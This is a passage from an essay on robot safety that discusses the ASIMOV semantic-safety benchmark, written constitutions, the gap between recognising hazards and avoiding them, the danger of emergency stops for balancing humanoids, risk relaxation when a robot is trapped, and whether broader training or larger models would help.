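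*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces *ASIMOV*, a benchmark that tests whether large models can judge such cases. Each item describes a context and gives an instruction, and some parts of the benchmark include an image of the scene. The model has to say whether the instruction is desirable, and it is scored on how well its answers agree with people's. The paper also tests whether a "constitution", a set of written rules, brings the answers closer to human judgement, and whether an automatic procedure can improve the rules by amending them.

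A written constitution lets a designer state constraints without knowing any geometry. One example in the paper is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which show how hard it is to write such rules well. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Suppose a survivor lies beyond the rubble and another person stands below it. The robot might injure the person below by crossing, or let the survivor die by waiting. Read as a hard constraint, the law forbids both. It does not include probabilities, so it gives no way to compare a 1 in 50,000 risk to one person with the likely death of another.

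A more specific rule could settle this case, for example by allowing a crossing when the survivor's risk is a thousand times greater. But it would not help with a different case, such as a gas leak. The researchers study this trade-off between specific and universal rules.

Accepting or rejecting an instruction also gives no estimate of how likely or severe the harm is. A model could correctly reject "cross while someone is underneath" without being able to distinguish a 2% fall rate from a 0.02% one. Matching people's judgements is a sensible target for everyday hazards, but their judgements of rare events are distorted, as prospect theory describes.

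Recognising a hazard is also different from avoiding it. Nakamura and colleagues did not test language models, but their experiments show the difference. In the block-lifting task, the policy had a penalty for knocking blocks over and still did so in 36% of runs. The classifier could identify fallen blocks, but only when it was too late to act. With the M&M's, the filter probably recognised the bag and still failed to prevent the spill. To avoid a hazard, a robot must recognise it, predict which actions lead to it, and have a safe action left. If a model recognised 95% of hazards and the robot avoided 64% of those (the proportion by which the filter reduced spills), about 61% of accidents would be prevented.

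Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could label the failure images in place of a person. A written rule would then determine the labels, and the labels would define the unsafe set that the filter keeps the robot out of. They point out that earlier methods for constraints in formal logic or language could use only conditions designed by hand from known quantities. But their own filter requires a new calculation of the safety value for every new constraint, so a robot that learned of a new hazard during a rescue could not add it to the filter immediately.

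### When stopping is dangerous

A car's usual fallback is to brake, and an emergency stop can cut the power to an industrial machine. Cutting the power is not safe for a robot that balances on two legs, because it needs power to stand.

A humanoid can be modelled as a 50-kilogram mass on top of a 0.9-metre stick. If its power fails while it leans by 2 degrees, it will lean by 30 degrees after about one second. The mass will hit the ground at about 4.2 metres per second, with about 440 joules of energy. Anyone close enough to press an emergency button may also be close enough for the robot to fall on.

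The risk calculation should therefore include the fallback itself. Suppose a monitor cuts the power whenever it detects possible danger, and gives a false alarm in 3% of rubble crossings. A false alarm delays a wheeled robot but makes a humanoid fall, which raises the humanoid's fall rate from 2% to about 5% and the mean cost of crossing the rubble from 13.8 to 19.4. With the monitor on, the humanoid should take the detour.

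ISO project 25785-1 concerns the safety of dynamically stable robots. A useful requirement for these robots has to define a safe state other than "power off". The robot could crouch or lie down before it shuts off, but this takes time, free floor space and a working balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. There may also be nowhere to lie down on rubble or stairs.

Dixit and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with robots that can stand still safely on most ground. Their planner, STEP, has several fallbacks. If it finds no good solution, it picks the best-scoring collision-free path from a stored set. If every path in the set leads to a collision, the robot slows down as much as it can but may still crash. A wheeled robot that tilts too far backs up slowly along the path it came by. Backing up is sensible if the ground behind the robot still holds, but STEP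 does not predict whether the rubble has moved.

If the robot is trapped, the software gradually accepts more risk until it finds a way out. In the rubble example, suppose a team allows only routes with a CVaR of at most 30 at α = 0.1. When the ceiling collapses onto the detour, only the rubble is left, with a CVaR of 48. If the software relaxes α to 0.19, the rubble's CVaR falls to 30 and the robot may cross, although the rubble is as dangerous as before. This may be the right decision, since the robot may be lost anyway if it stays. But the stated risk level then applies only while an acceptable route exists. To control what happens after that, a team has to specify the order in which the software relaxes the robot's limits and how bad it is to stay put.

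### Would broader training or larger models help?

One objection is that the robots in these studies had too little experience. Developers can widen the range of conditions in domain randomisation, and larger models trained on more data should recognise more kinds of terrain, objects and danger.

Wide randomisation helps with wrong probabilities, but a policy chosen for its average over many simulated buildings may not suit the one the robot is in. Suppose training draws the fall rate uniformly from 1% to 5%. The average is 3%, so crossing the rubble has a mean cost of 15.7 and a risk-neutral policy crosses. That is the wrong choice in a building where the true rate is 5%, but the robot will still cross unless it can tell from its sensors what kind of rubble it faces. CVaR at 0.1 over the possible fall rates is 19.1, so a policy that minimises CVaR would take the detour. But the designer's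 range stops at 5%, so the calculation does not cover rubble where the robot falls 9% of the time.

Randomisation prepares a robot for the effects of earlier events only if the simulator models how those effects arise. If the simulator just picks a new friction value for each run, the robot learns that floors differ, but not that walking through mud makes the next ten slabs more slippery, because the simulator doesn't include that effect.

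Cai and colleagues tested the effect of data volume on synthetic terrain by multiplying the number of traction measurements by up to 10,000. For most of the training methods they compared, too many measurements made predictions on new terrain worse, but their own combined method kept improving. All the additional measurements came from the same circular paths, so the result shows only that repeating familiar terrain can make a model overconfident elsewhere. It does not count against the reply's recommendation to collect data from a wider variety of places.

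The M&M's failure partly supports the reply. Nakamura and colleagues used the smallest version of their pretrained image encoder, with 14 million parameters, and a world model that had seen only one kind of bag. A larger encoder might not have helped, since they think recognition was not the problem. Recordings of stiff bags might well have prevented the failure. More experience is therefore a plausible remedy for hazards that developers can stage easily and often, but it is less promising for injuries or for a collapse that looks different each time.

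Larger models may also recognise more of the hazards in an open list. Someone must still decide how much risk to the person below the rubble is acceptable for the sake of the survivor beyond it, because people disagree about that and more data about rubble will not settle it. A better-trained humanoid should stumble and need its emergency stop less often, but the energy of its fall depends on its mass and height, which training does not change.
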